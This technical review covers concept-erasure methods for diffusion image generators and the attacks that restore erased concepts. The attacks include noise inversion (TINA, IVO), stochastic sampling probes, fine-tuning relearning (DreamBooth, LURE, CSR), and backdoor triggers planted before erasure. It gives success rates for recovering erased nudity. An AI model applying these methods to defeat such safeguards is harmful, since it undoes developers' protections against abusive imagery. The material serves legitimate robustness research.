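$$z_t=a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t),$$

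where $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend only on the noise levels. The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides. Standard inversion gets around this by evaluating the denoiser at $z_{t-1}$ instead, and the resulting errors build up over the 50 steps. TINA starts from that estimate and then improves it by gradient descent on the mismatch between the two sides:

$$\min_{z_t}\ \big\|a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)-z_t\big\|^2 .$$

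Neither the concept's name nor a detector appears in this objective. It only asks for a path that the sampler can retrace accurately.

Xiang and colleagues took their target pictures from the unerased Stable Diffusion v1.4 and tested three robust erasers:

| Eraser and concept | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion | TINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn, nudity | 23.24% | 76.76% | 78.87% |
| RECE, nudity | 63.38% | 66.90% | 80.28% |
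| STEREO, nudity | 25.35% | 16.90% | 80.99% |
| AdvUnlearn, Van Gogh's style | 2% | 44% | 70% |
| RECE, Van Gogh's style | 64% | 40% | 74% |
| STEREO, Van Gogh's style | 0% | 4% | 44% |
| STEREO, tench | 2% | 2% | 72% |

STEREO's results changed most. It had resisted concept inversion, the attack it was trained on, but TINA made it generate nudity and tench on most attempts. Against AdvUnlearn's nudity model, TINA succeeded on only three more of the 142 prompts than a learned embedding did.

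The success rate depended heavily on the accuracy of the inversion. When Xiang and colleagues attacked an ESD model with tench erased, ordinary text-guided inversion succeeded on 30% of attempts, TINA with too few refinement steps on 46%, and full TINA on 70%. EasyInv, a general-purpose inversion method run without text, recovered tench from STEREO on 24% of attempts, compared with 72% for TINA. A low success rate under one inversion method therefore does not show that the picture cannot be recovered.

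TINA is less useful to an attacker than these numbers suggest, because the attacker must already have the forbidden picture and gets back an approximate copy of it. RECALL and REFORGE also need one picture of the concept, but they can produce new pictures that follow a prompt.

### IVO: optimising the starting noise for a prompt

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a later attack, Initial latent Variable Optimization (IVO), alongside a new eraser. IVO inverts a reference picture to get a starting noise, then adjusts that noise while keeping the prompt fixed. One loss brings the erased model's predictions closer to the base model's for the same prompt. Another limits how far the result may drift from the prompt's meaning.

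The first of these losses makes essentially the same comparison as AdvUnlearn's inner attack, but IVO changes the starting noise, while AdvUnlearn changes the prompt. Li and colleagues tested IVO on eight erasers and found that it restored concepts more effectively than the other attacks they tried. They also measured how well the outputs matched their prompts, because an attack can score highly by fooling the detector without producing a recognisable picture.

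IVO needs the weights of both the erased model and the base model. Anyone with the base model can generate the concept directly, so IVO makes more sense as an auditing tool than as a threat. Using the base model also makes it harder to tell what the erased model has retained, because the base model's predictions guide the search along with the reference picture, and either could supply information that the erased model has lost.

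### Why a redrawn picture is weak evidence of memory

Some attack inputs can carry much more information than others. M-ErasureBench (2025), as Li and colleagues describe it, tests erasers with text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, a learned token embedding has 768 numbers, while an inverted latent, which serves as the starting noise, has 16,384, as many as the compressed picture. Because the noise can hold the entire picture, success with an inverted latent is weaker evidence that the model retains the concept than success with a learned embedding.

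The DDIM formula shows how far this can go. Imagine a useless denoiser that has learned nothing about pictures and always predicts the same fixed noise pattern $n$. For any picture latent $x$, the path

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,n$$

satisfies the sampling equations at every step, because the sampler subtracts $n$ and finds $x$ again each time. Inversion would lead to a starting noise that is almost entirely $n$ with a faint copy of the picture underneath, and sampling would return the picture exactly. TINA's loss would be zero at once. By this test, the useless denoiser would remember every picture in the world.

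Checking the plausibility of the noise does not rule this case out. For a latent $z$ with $d$ numbers, the negative log-likelihood is

$$\tfrac12\|z\|^2+\tfrac d2\log 2\pi ,$$

so it depends only on the length of $z$. If $n$ is itself an ordinary draw of random noise, the starting point has a normal length and passes, even though it contains a hidden copy of the picture. A normal length also doesn't mean that a user who draws noise at random would ever come across that point.

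Real denoisers, by contrast, respond to what is in the latent, and that response can make a picture hard to recover. Rusanovsky and colleagues found some evidence of this when they cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result. The model redrew the scrambled picture poorly, with a PSNR of 15 decibels. The starting noise was also less plausible, with a negative log-likelihood of about 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact church. Random noise of this size averages about 23,250 with a standard deviation of about 90, so the intact church is roughly two standard deviations below the average and the scrambled one about seven above.

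This control shows that the model's knowledge of pictures affects inversion, but it doesn't separate knowledge of the erased concept from general knowledge of images, because a scrambled picture lacks the structure common to nearly all natural images. A model could use general knowledge of walls, edges and sky to redraw a church accurately without knowing churches as a category. The successful inversion of ordinary COCO photographs fits that explanation too. Rusanovsky and colleagues explicitly define "memory" as the model's ability to generate the picture, whether from training or by generalising. Their results support the claim of memory in this sense better than the stronger claim that the erased concept's own representation survives.

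A more direct control would be to invert pictures of a concept that the model never learned to draw. Xiang and colleagues could have run this control on PixArt, a generator with a transformer as its denoiser. They wanted to repeat their tench experiment on it but found that it could not draw a tench even before erasure. They switched to parachutes, and TINA recovered those from an ESD version of the model. If they had also inverted pictures of tench, success would have shown that TINA can redraw things the model never learned, and failure would have made their other results much more convincing.

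Xiang and colleagues also plotted the noise vectors that TINA found for four erased objects. The vectors looked alike, but the denoiser's internal activations in response to them formed a separate cluster for each object. They take this as confirmation that knowledge of the objects persists. However, they computed each object's noise on a different erased model, so differences between the models could have separated the clusters. The denoiser could also be reacting to visual features that the noise carries in from the target pictures.

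A successful picture attack shows that the erased model can output the concept. That may be all that matters to a developer who wants to prevent misuse, because a service is unsafe if one reference picture is enough to get new nude images from it, whether or not the concept remains in the model's weights. The attack does not show that the concept remains there, since the picture may supply information the model lacks. Methods that probe a model without a reference picture avoid this objection.

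AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder but keeps the base model's denoiser, and TINA never uses the concept's name. Running TINA on AdvUnlearn is therefore like running it on a model with no erasure, apart from any change in how the retrained encoder represents an empty prompt. TINA's rates there, 78.87% for nudity and 70% for Van Gogh's style, are roughly what it would achieve on the original model.

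By that measure, RECE gave no protection against TINA on either concept, and STEREO gave none on nudity. RECE's result makes sense because its edits target the concept's name and wouldn't be expected to change what the model generates from an empty prompt.

STEREO did make a difference on Van Gogh's style. TINA's success rate was 44%, compared with 70% against AdvUnlearn, and when it failed, the model kept the composition but lost the brushwork and bold colours. This is the clearest sign in these tests that adversarial training against learned embeddings can change how a denoiser treats a concept when no prompt is present. Xiang and colleagues suggest that STEREO disturbed the model's internal representation of the style. But STEREO can also damage image quality in general, and a damaged denoiser might lose any artist's brushwork. Inverting paintings by other artists on the same model would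 distinguish these explanations, but they report no such test.

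## Do they resist changes to the sampling process alone?

An attacker can change how the sampler turns noise into a picture without changing the prompt, the embeddings or the weights. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested seven erasers this way, including two robust ones, RECE and STEREO. With extra random noise during sampling, a classifier recognised the erased object in 13.0% of RECE's pictures and 1.1% of STEREO's. STEREO's training had also removed much of the model's ability to draw other things, which may partly explain the lower figure.

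### Avoiding a concept or losing it

Lu and colleagues distinguish two things that an eraser might do. In guidance-based avoidance, it changes the model's response to the prompt, so that the concept's name steers the picture elsewhere. In destruction-based removal, it makes the model less likely to produce the concept at all, even without a prompt, while guidance works as before. Bayes' rule shows the difference:

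$$P(x\mid c)\ \propto\ P(x)\,P(c\mid x).$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability that the model draws picture $x$ with no prompt, and $P(c\mid x)$ is how strongly it associates $x$ with the prompt $c$. Avoidance changes $P(c\mid x)$, while destruction lowers $P(x)$ for every picture that shows the concept. Either change makes the concept appear rarely when a user names it, so testing with ordinary prompts cannot distinguish them.

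ESD's design looks like avoidance, since its loss sets a target only for predictions made with the concept's name. Gradient ascent, a cruder method that Lu and colleagues included for comparison, should come closer to destruction. It reverses the ordinary training loss on 500 pictures of the concept, so the model becomes worse at denoising them. Task Vector, a related method, trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more strongly, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

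The two accounts predict different replacements for the erased concept. If an eraser destroys the concept but leaves guidance intact, the prompt should still steer generation towards the same place, and the model should produce the nearest thing it can still draw. If the eraser only interferes with guidance, the results should vary more. Lu and colleagues found this pattern when they generated pictures from the concept's name at increasing strengths of erasure. Gradient ascent and Task Vector often converged on one substitute, while ESD's pictures varied more. The researchers caution that the division is not absolute, and that interfering with guidance can also produce a consistent substitute.

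### Adding noise at every step

Lu and colleagues used a version of the DDIM sampler that adds fresh noise at every step:

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0+\sqrt{\big|1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-s\,\sigma_t^2\big|}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)+s\,\sigma_t\,\epsilon_t .$$

As before, $\hat z_0$ is the sampler's current estimate of the clean latent. The new last term adds fresh random noise $\epsilon_t$, where $\sigma_t$ is the noise's usual size at step $t$ and $s$ scales it. Setting $s=0$ gives the deterministic sampler that noise inversion uses, and $s=1$ gives an ordinary stochastic sampler. When $s>1$, the latents contain more noise than the denoiser was trained on at that step, and the absolute value keeps the square root defined.

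For each prompt, the team tried six values of $s$ from 1.0 to 1.85, each combined with four small adjustments to the added noise. They then used CLIP to pick the picture that best matched the concept from the resulting 24. The probe requires control over the sampler, but it doesn't require gradients, the base model or a picture of the concept.

Lu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why adding random noise during sampling should bring back an erased concept. They assume that the erased model's predictions still contain a weak signal of the concept at certain latents on the way to a picture of it, and that erasure has moved the deterministic sampling paths away from those latents. Random noise at each step widens the set of latents that the sampler can reach. A theorem about random processes then implies that the sampler has a positive probability of coming near the concept's latents,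 where the remaining signal may move the picture towards the concept.

The argument shows only that recovery has a positive probability, which can be far too small to matter. It also assumes that the model has kept part of the concept, which is what the experiment is meant to test. Finally, it applies to any amount of added noise, so it does not explain why adding more than the usual amount should help.

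The experiment covered 13 concepts: ten objects, such as churches, parachutes and French horns, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Lu and colleagues used two metrics. A CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a description of the concept, and class accuracy is the share of pictures for which an object classifier ranks the erased object first. For three ordinary erasers, they also compared different samplers. These are the class accuracies:

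| Sampler | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic DDIM | 4.4% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| DDIM with the usual noise ($s=1$) | 18.3% | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| DDPM, a standard stochastic sampler | 16.9% | 20.4% | 13.0% |
| Extra noise, best of 24 pictures | 21.9% | 30.7% | 27.7% |

Much of the increase came from the randomness of a standard stochastic sampler. Switching to one made UCE's erased objects reappear about four times as often, so a user could bring them back just by changing a setting. The extra noise added only four to five percentage points for UCE, but about 14 for ESD-u. If the standard samplers had just one attempt per prompt, some of that gain must come from choosing the best of 24 pictures rather than from the noise.

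The noise probe still provides cleaner evidence than the picture attacks. Random noise contains no information about churches, and CLIP only chooses among finished pictures, so when a church appears, the model must have been able to draw one. Lu and colleagues conclude that UCE and both variants of ESD leave the concept in the model and only weakly guide generation away from it.

### How the robust erasers compare

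The table below gives class accuracies for all seven erasers. "Completion" means the erased model finished a picture begun by the base model. The last column shows how often each model correctly drew the concepts it was supposed to keep.

| Eraser | Ordinary prompt | Extra noise | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
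| ESD-x | 3.6% | 30.7% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |
| RECE (robust) | 4.0% | 13.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| STEREO (robust) | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |

RECE is UCE plus a search for vectors that restore the erased concept, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what RECE's adversarial training contributes. Under extra noise, recovery fell from 21.9% with UCE to 13.0% with RECE. The white-box prompt attack UnlearnDiffAtk recovered 7.2% from RECE in the same study, so testing with that attack alone would have overstated RECE's safety against an attacker who only changed the sampler.

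STEREO was the most resistant to extra noise, although its training never varied the sampling process. Its CLIP score under the noise probe was also the lowest of the seven, at 24.6, compared with 27.0 for RECE and 28.0 for ESD-x. So the low accuracy does not depend on one classifier, although CLIP was also used to select the pictures.

The final version of the study includes a stronger probe. Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate, from a noisy latent, whether the picture will show the erased concept. At each denoising step, they nudged the latent to raise the classifier's confidence. An unofficial summary of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* on the website Paper Notes gives a recovery rate of 5.8% for STEREO, rising to 20.3% when the probe also adds noise. The rates for RECE are 33.3% and 36.7%, and those for UCE are 45.6% and 75.6%. If these second-hand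 figures are right, a modified sampler can recover concepts erased by STEREO much more often than the 1.1% rate under noise alone suggests. However, the classifier was trained to recognize the concept, so it may supply some of the information that the erased model lacks.

### Finishing a picture that the base model began

In diffusion completion, the base model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps with the concept's prompt. The erased model then runs the remaining steps on the unfinished latent. Completion needs the base model, as IVO does, so it is a diagnostic test rather than a practical attack.

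It also gives the erased model part of the image. After five steps, the latent is still mostly noise, but the base model has begun to set the layout, and after ten steps more of the concept is in place. The erased model might finish a church because it retains a representation of churches, or because it can sharpen almost any outline it is given. Noise inversion has a more severe form of this problem, since the starting noise can encode the whole image.

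RECE did poorly on this probe. After the base model ran the first five steps, RECE produced a recognisable version of the erased object in 36.5% of cases, compared with 42.7% for UCE. Each figure has a standard deviation of about three points, so the gap is weak evidence that RECE's training helped. RECE's advantage was clearer after ten steps, when the rates were 45.4% for RECE and 62.1% for UCE.

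STEREO's recovery rate rose from 3.2% after five steps to 21.2% after ten. Concept inversion, the attack STEREO was trained on, had a recovery rate of 6.3% in the same study. The rate for gradient ascent barely changed, reaching only 3.2% after ten steps. STEREO was more likely to complete a clearer outline than a faint one, which suggests that it had not removed the concept entirely.

In the in-painting probe, which gives the model even more help, Lu and colleagues covered a square in the middle of a picture of the concept and had the erased model fill it in. The square measured 225 by 225 pixels in a 512 by 512 picture, leaving about 81% of the picture visible. Class accuracy was 77.7% for the unerased model and between 61.7% and 69.1% for the seven erasers, with STEREO at 63.8% and RECE at 68.2%. These accuracies are weak evidence about erasure, because a classifier can often recognise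 a garbage truck from its visible edges, whatever the model paints in the middle.

For the CLIP score, they therefore looked only at the filled square. The unerased model scored 29.5, RECE 26.3 and STEREO 22.7. STEREO had the lowest score of the seven, while RECE was close to UCE, which scored 26.9. On this measure too, STEREO changed how the denoiser handles visible signs of the concept, while RECE changed it very little.

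### Why a low recovery rate does not prove removal

*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), which introduces another eraser, cites in-painting and completion as evidence that many erased models retain traces of the concept. A newer eraser called HiRM shows why a low score is not evidence that no traces remain.

In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) retrained only the first block of the text encoder. The variant they tested with these probes, HiRM-S, is trained to move the encoder's final output for the concept's name towards the output for another concept, usually a broader category. The training uses no adversarial search and leaves the denoiser unchanged.

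HiRM-S let through 9.4% of erased objects under five-step completion and 7.0% under extra noise, while its accuracy on unrelated concepts was 81.1%. STEREO let through less, 3.2% and 1.1%, but that accuracy was only 52.8%. Lee and colleagues present HiRM-S as a better balance between robustness and usefulness. They took the figures for STEREO and the other erasers from Lu and colleagues instead of rerunning those models, so small differences may come from the set-up. They also tested completion only after five steps, where STEREO had looked strong too.

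HiRM-S leaves the base model's denoiser unchanged, so in the completion probe the same denoiser begins and finishes the picture. That denoiser can draw the concept, but it fails more than 90% of the time because the changed prompt vectors pull the picture towards something else. HiRM-S is therefore a case of avoidance by the definitions of Lu and colleagues, but its scores are closer to those of gradient ascent than to those of UCE or ESD. Strong misdirection can produce scores much like those of destruction, at least when the probe keeps the original prompt.

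### Why damage can look like robustness

A low recovery rate, like a low attack success rate, can also mean that the model has become worse at drawing in general. Gradient ascent has no special defence against attacks, yet it did better than RECE on every probe and better than STEREO on completion. It also had the lowest accuracy on unrelated concepts, at 52.2%, followed by STEREO at 52.8% and Task Vector at 60.4%. These three models had the lowest completion rates after five steps, while the four erasers that kept this accuracy above 70% all had completion rates above 30%.

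General damage does not fully explain STEREO's results, however. If STEREO had resisted completion no better than RECE, and general damage had reduced recovery in proportion to the accuracy lost on unrelated concepts, its recovery rate would be about 27% after five steps and 33% after ten. Lu and colleagues measured 3.2% and 21.2%. STEREO therefore suppresses the erased concept more than other concepts, though the gap between this rough estimate and the measured rate narrows as the base model supplies more of the picture.

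The estimate assumes that the damage is spread evenly, which may not be true. Lu and colleagues tested each model on the other 12 concepts in their set, but these can have as little in common with the erased concept as a chainsaw has with a church. Damage to more closely related concepts could be much worse. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports a severe case for the concept "horse". STEREO erased it completely, but accuracy on other concepts in the same domain fell to 20.74%, compared with 71.23% for the original model. The horse result is not typical of STEREO, which did far better on the other four concepts by another of the study's retention measures.

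In the same test, AdvUnlearn erased horses in 97.5% of cases and kept an accuracy of 65.38%, so adversarial training doesn't necessarily cause this much damage. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues ran the sampling probes on AdvUnlearn. Like HiRM, AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, so even a very low recovery rate wouldn't show whether its denoiser could still draw the concept.

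## Does the erasure survive fine-tuning or a planted trigger?

Further training can bring an erased concept back within minutes, even in a model erased with RECE. This is only weak evidence that the concept had stayed in the weights, because a capable generator can also learn a concept it never had. Triggers planted before the erasure are more informative, and they worked against all three robust erasers tested.

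Fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept deliberately or by accident. In deliberate relearning, an attacker trains the erased model to draw the concept again. In accidental revival, someone fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose and the concept returns. A planted trigger is a separate threat, in which an attacker ties a secret word to the concept before erasure so that the word still produces the concept afterwards. The attacks simulated in training robust erasers don't cover later changes to the weights or anything hidden in them beforehand.

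### Relearning from a few pictures

DreamBooth is a personalisation technique that teaches a generator a new subject from a handful of pictures by training the weights to associate them with a rare word. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, used it on models erased with ESD and UCE. The training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{rare}},t)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z'_t,c_{\text{class}},t)\big\|^2 .$$

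The first term uses pictures of the erased concept. The second uses pictures of a broader category and limits damage to the model's other abilities. Concept inversion also minimises the first term, but it changes only one embedding, while DreamBooth changes the denoiser.

They also tried a reversed version of ESD, which trains the model towards the concept instead of away from it. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object, averaged over ten classes.

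| State of the model | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 74.88% | 74.88% |
| After erasure | 0.48% | 11.24% |
| After DreamBooth, 500 steps | 46.98% | 58.25% |
| After reversed ESD, about 200 steps | 76.68% | 48.80% |

On a single consumer graphics card, DreamBooth took about four minutes and reversed ESD about six.

Some results suggest that DreamBooth was teaching the model the concepts rather than uncovering them. After UCE, the model still drew golf balls in 68.5% of pictures, but DreamBooth lowered this to 15%. DreamBooth raised chainsaws to 98.5%, above the unerased model's 77.25%. For five painters' styles erased with ESD, the average CLIP similarity to a description of the style was 0.219 before erasure, 0.093 after it and 0.666 after DreamBooth. Recovery alone cannot explain a score three times the original, so the training pictures must have contributed, although Liu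 and Zhang interpret the high scores as evidence that the styles had survived in the model.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LURE*, needed only three pictures per concept. They left the text encoder unchanged and trained the denoiser for 1,000 steps to predict the noise in those pictures when given the concept's ordinary name. They tested UCE, RECE and SPEED, an eraser that restricts its weight changes to directions that should not affect other concepts. Each model had four objects erased, and the attack restored all four together:

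| Erased object | Before erasure | UCE | RECE | SPEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English springer | 95.2% | 0% → 92.0% | 0% → 79.8% | 0.6% → 95.8% |
| French horn | 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 99.0% | 1.2% → 100% |
| Golf ball | 95.2% | 0.2% → 100% | 0% → 85.8% | 42.2% → 99.8% |
| Parachute | 96.2% | 0% → 95.8% | 0% → 81.4% | 1.4% → 99.4% |

RECE is the only robust eraser in these relearning experiments. Its average after the attack was 86.5%, compared with 97.0% for UCE, the method it builds on. RECE's extra rounds may therefore make relearning slightly harder, but the gap shrank to less than two percentage points when Sun and colleagues erased only springers and golf balls. The attack also raised the RECE model's CLIP score for nudity from 20.59 to 29.60, close to the unerased model's 30.98.

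These rates benefit from a filter, a small classifier that LURE trains to recognise concepts from latents. LURE accepts a generated picture only if the classifier ranks the intended concept first. In an ablation on three objects, removing the filter reduced the rate for parachutes from 95.8% to 78.2% and for tench from 69.6% to 36.2%. Plain joint training reached only 69.4% for parachutes, 13.2% for tench and 9.6% for springers. Sun and colleagues attribute this to interference between concepts learned together, which LURE reduces with an extra loss term.

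They also argue mathematically that fine-tuning can recover an erased concept. Assuming the model is smooth and certain matrices of second derivatives are invertible, they derive a weight change that restores the match between prompt and picture. But such a change exists for any eraser that edits the weights, because one can reverse its edits, so the argument doesn't show how much of the concept the erased weights still contain.

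### Relearning from the unerased model

Reversed ESD gives the erased model a target built from noise predictions:

$$\epsilon(z_t,c^*,t)+\gamma\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big].$$

Here $c$ is the erased concept, such as a church, and $c^*$ is a broader one, such as a building. The formula in *Erased or Dormant?* does not make clear whether these predictions come from the base model or the erased model. The result for ESD suggests they come from the base model, because ESD trains the bracketed difference to point away from the concept, so amplifying the erased model's own difference should strengthen the erasure.

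Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, explicitly use the unerased model as a teacher. Their attack, CSR, works on both Stable Diffusion v1.4 and FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator with a transformer in place of the U-Net. FLUX predicts a velocity, the direction between picture and noise, rather than the noise itself. Writing $f$ for whichever quantity the model predicts, the target is

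$$f_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing,t)+\eta\,\big[f_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)-f_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big],\qquad \eta=3.$$

This is the ESD target with the minus sign changed to a plus. The base model also generates 40 pictures of the concept, so the attacker needs no outside pictures. The attack adds noise to these pictures to get the latents $z_t$. Training takes 500 steps and about 2.4 minutes on Stable Diffusion, or 200 steps and about five minutes on FLUX. One update covers every later prompt, whereas some of the prompt attacks in the comparison took up to 52 minutes for a single prompt.

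Tae and colleagues tested six erasers, including ESD, MACE and Ablating Concepts. None trains against inputs that restore the erased concept. One of the six, EAP, does use an adversarial search, but to find and protect harmless concepts that the erasure damages.

| Pictures with explicit nudity | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 52.28% | 19.65% |
| After erasure, average of six erasers | 8.60% | 7.60% |
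| After CSR, average of six erasers | 40.29% | 50.47% |

On FLUX, models attacked with CSR produced nudity about two and a half times as often as the model did before erasure, so CSR did more than restore the original behaviour. With $\eta=1$, CSR's target is exactly the base model's prediction. In single-run tests on ESD, this setting reached only 17.89% on Stable Diffusion and 10.88% on FLUX, while the default $\eta=3$ reached 32.98% and 38.25%.

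The training latents also mattered. When Tae and colleagues replaced the 40 pictures with landscapes but kept the nudity direction as the target, the success rate on Stable Diffusion fell from 32.98% to 10.53%. On FLUX it fell to 2.81%, slightly below the erased model's own rate.

CSR's success is weak evidence that an eraser left the concept in the model, because the teacher supplies the concept during training. CSR and IVO both need the base model, so they are more useful as audits than as attacks.

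### How fast would a new concept be learned?

Personalisation techniques rely on generators' ability to learn new subjects quickly. Liu and Zhang describe a paradox in which personalisation can reinstate whatever erasure removes. But if a few hundred training steps can teach a model a subject it has never seen, then recovering an erased subject in as many steps, as in their test, doesn't show that the model had retained it.

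The missing control is a comparison of learning speeds. Let $N_{\text{erased}}$ be the number of steps that the erased model needs to reach a fixed success rate on the erased concept, and $N_{\text{new}}$ the number it needs for a comparable concept it never knew. The saving is

$$1-\frac{N_{\text{erased}}}{N_{\text{new}}}.$$

If relearning the erased concept takes 100 fine-tuning steps and learning a new concept takes 400, the saving is 75%, which suggests that much of the erased concept survived. A saving near zero would suggest that the model had to learn the erased concept from scratch.

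None of the three relearning studies ran this control. Pham and colleagues came closest with their earlier check of whether concept inversion can teach a model something new, but they compared example pictures and did not measure learning speed.

Tae and colleagues tested CSR against ESD on Stable Diffusion and found that it restored nudity in 11.93% of pictures after 125 steps, 21.75% after 250, 27.02% after 375 and 32.98% after 500. They did not measure the same curve for a concept new to the model, so we cannot tell whether this recovery is fast or slow.

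The comparison concept should be similar to the erased one. A model that knows many breeds of dog should learn an unfamiliar breed faster than an unfamiliar machine, so the control for an erased springer should be a breed the model doesn't know. The same erased model should learn both concepts, so that any general damage slows both.

An attack that trains on the concept's own name, as LURE and CSR do, must first undo ESD's push away from the concept, so the concept could seem slow to return even if it is still intact in the model. Training on a new word, as DreamBooth does, avoids this problem.

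CSR needs a different control because its teacher must already be able to generate the new concept. One could first train a copy of the base model to generate an invented character, then use that copy as the teacher for a model that was never trained on the character. The number of steps the second model needs to learn the character would show how quickly CSR can transfer a concept from scratch.

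An attacker can undo some robust erasers without any training. Restoring the original text encoder undoes AdvUnlearn, and removing the added modules undoes Receler. A relearning test on these methods would still measure how well the modified parts resist fine-tuning, but it would not test the easiest way to recover the concept.

### Revival by accident

Developers often fine-tune a model in several rounds, one of which may erase a concept. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) report in *Unstable Unlearning* that common, benign updates after the erasure can accidentally bring the concept back, which they call "concept resurgence". A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that passed its tests will remain safe after the next update.

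If an erased concept returns after fine-tuning on data that contain no examples of it, that can be better evidence that the model retained the concept than if it returns after deliberate retraining. The model cannot have learned the concept from those data, so there is no need to compare learning speeds.

Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a linear diffusion model to explain why resurgence occurs. An even simpler linear example shows one way it can happen. Suppose that a matrix $W_0$ turns prompt vectors into outputs, and that an eraser adds the edit $u c^{\top}$, where $c$ is the unit-length vector for the concept's name. The edit changes the output for the name by $u$. A developer then trains the matrix on a harmless concept with unit vector $h$, which the original matrix already handled correctly. Starting from the edited matrix, gradient descent ends at

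$$W_0+u\,c^{\top}(I-hh^{\top}),$$

so the change that remains at the erased concept's name is

$$u\,(1-s^2),\qquad s=c^{\top}h .$$

If a harmless concept's vector has a similarity $s$ of 0.5 to the erased concept's vector $c$, fine-tuning on the harmless concept undoes a quarter of the erasure, even with no pictures of the erased concept. Fine-tuning on several harmless concepts can undo all of it if some combination of their vectors points in the direction of $c$.

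In this example, the harmless training on $h$ weakens the erasure only because the eraser had also changed the output for $h$, which gave the training something to correct. Penalties that preserve harmless concepts may therefore help prevent fine-tuning from accidentally reviving the erased concept, at least when the fine-tuning uses concepts the penalties cover. Real denoisers are not linear, so this is a possible mechanism, not a prediction of how they behave.

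Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Not Forgotten*, saved models at successive stages of celebrity erasure and found traces of resurgence in MACE and in RECE, a robust eraser. The later stages were further rounds of erasure rather than harmless updates, and most of the models in the experiment had been poisoned beforehand, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary update would revive a concept that RECE had erased.

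### Triggers planted before the erasure

*Erased but Not Forgotten* mainly studies a backdoor attack. An attacker trains a generator to treat a trigger, such as a random string of letters, as the name of a celebrity or other concept. A developer then downloads the model, erases the concept and checks that its name no longer produces it. If the link to the trigger survives, the attacker can recover the concept by including the trigger in an ordinary prompt.

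Braun and colleagues planted triggers in four ways:

- Poisoned data: they trained on a collection in which 1% of the examples paired pictures of the concept with captions containing the trigger. This attacker only has to publish the examples and wait for someone to train on them.
- Text encoder: they trained the encoder to give the trigger the same vectors as the concept's name.
- Cross-attention: they recomputed the key and value matrices so that the trigger produced the concept's output.
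- Whole denoiser: they trained small additions to all the denoiser's layers until its prediction for the trigger matched the original model's prediction for the concept.

Writing $\tau$ for the trigger's prompt vectors and $c_{\text{e}}$ for the concept's, the last method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c_{\text{e}},t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tau,t)\big\|^2,$$

with further terms that hold the model's behaviour on other prompts in place. Before any erasure, this trigger produced the intended celebrity in 91.84% of pictures. Recognition of other celebrities and overall image quality barely changed, so ordinary use would not reveal it.

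The table shows how often the trigger still produced the erased object after each eraser had run. The classifier had ten classes, so chance is about 10%.

| Eraser | Poisoned data | Text encoder | Cross-attention | Whole denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 47.7% | 8.5% | 38.0% | 70.8% |
| UCE | 83.8% | 9.8% | 92.0% | 94.2% |
| MACE | 64.5% | 13.0% | 74.4% | 73.5% |
| RECE (robust) | 92.7% | 12.1% | 6.3% | 94.4% |
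| Receler (robust) | 39.1% | 11.9% | 11.7% | 34.9% |
| AdvUnlearn (robust) | 28.4% | 82.8% | 44.1% | 61.6% |

For celebrities, the highest success rate was 82.48%, against UCE. The whole-denoiser trigger succeeded in 79.72% of pictures from RECE, 57.08% from AdvUnlearn and 18.96% from Receler. Poisoned data succeeded more often against RECE (80.16%) and Receler (36.32%), but almost never against AdvUnlearn.

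For nudity, Braun and colleagues counted exposed body parts across 931 prompts. With the whole-denoiser trigger, the count rose from 52 to 819 for RECE, almost 16 times higher, from 34 to 131 for Receler, and from 18 to 38 for AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn's highest count was 63, with a trigger in the text encoder. That is three and a half times its normal count, but far below ESD's count of 197 without any attack.

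Receler's resistance came with damage to concepts it was not meant to erase. Even without a planted trigger, erasing one celebrity lowered the recognition rate for other celebrities from 91.60% in the original model to 67.44%. AdvUnlearn caused no such loss. Braun and colleagues used a faster, approximate inner attack for AdvUnlearn and 100 iterations instead of 1,000 for Receler, so the full methods might remove triggers more reliably.

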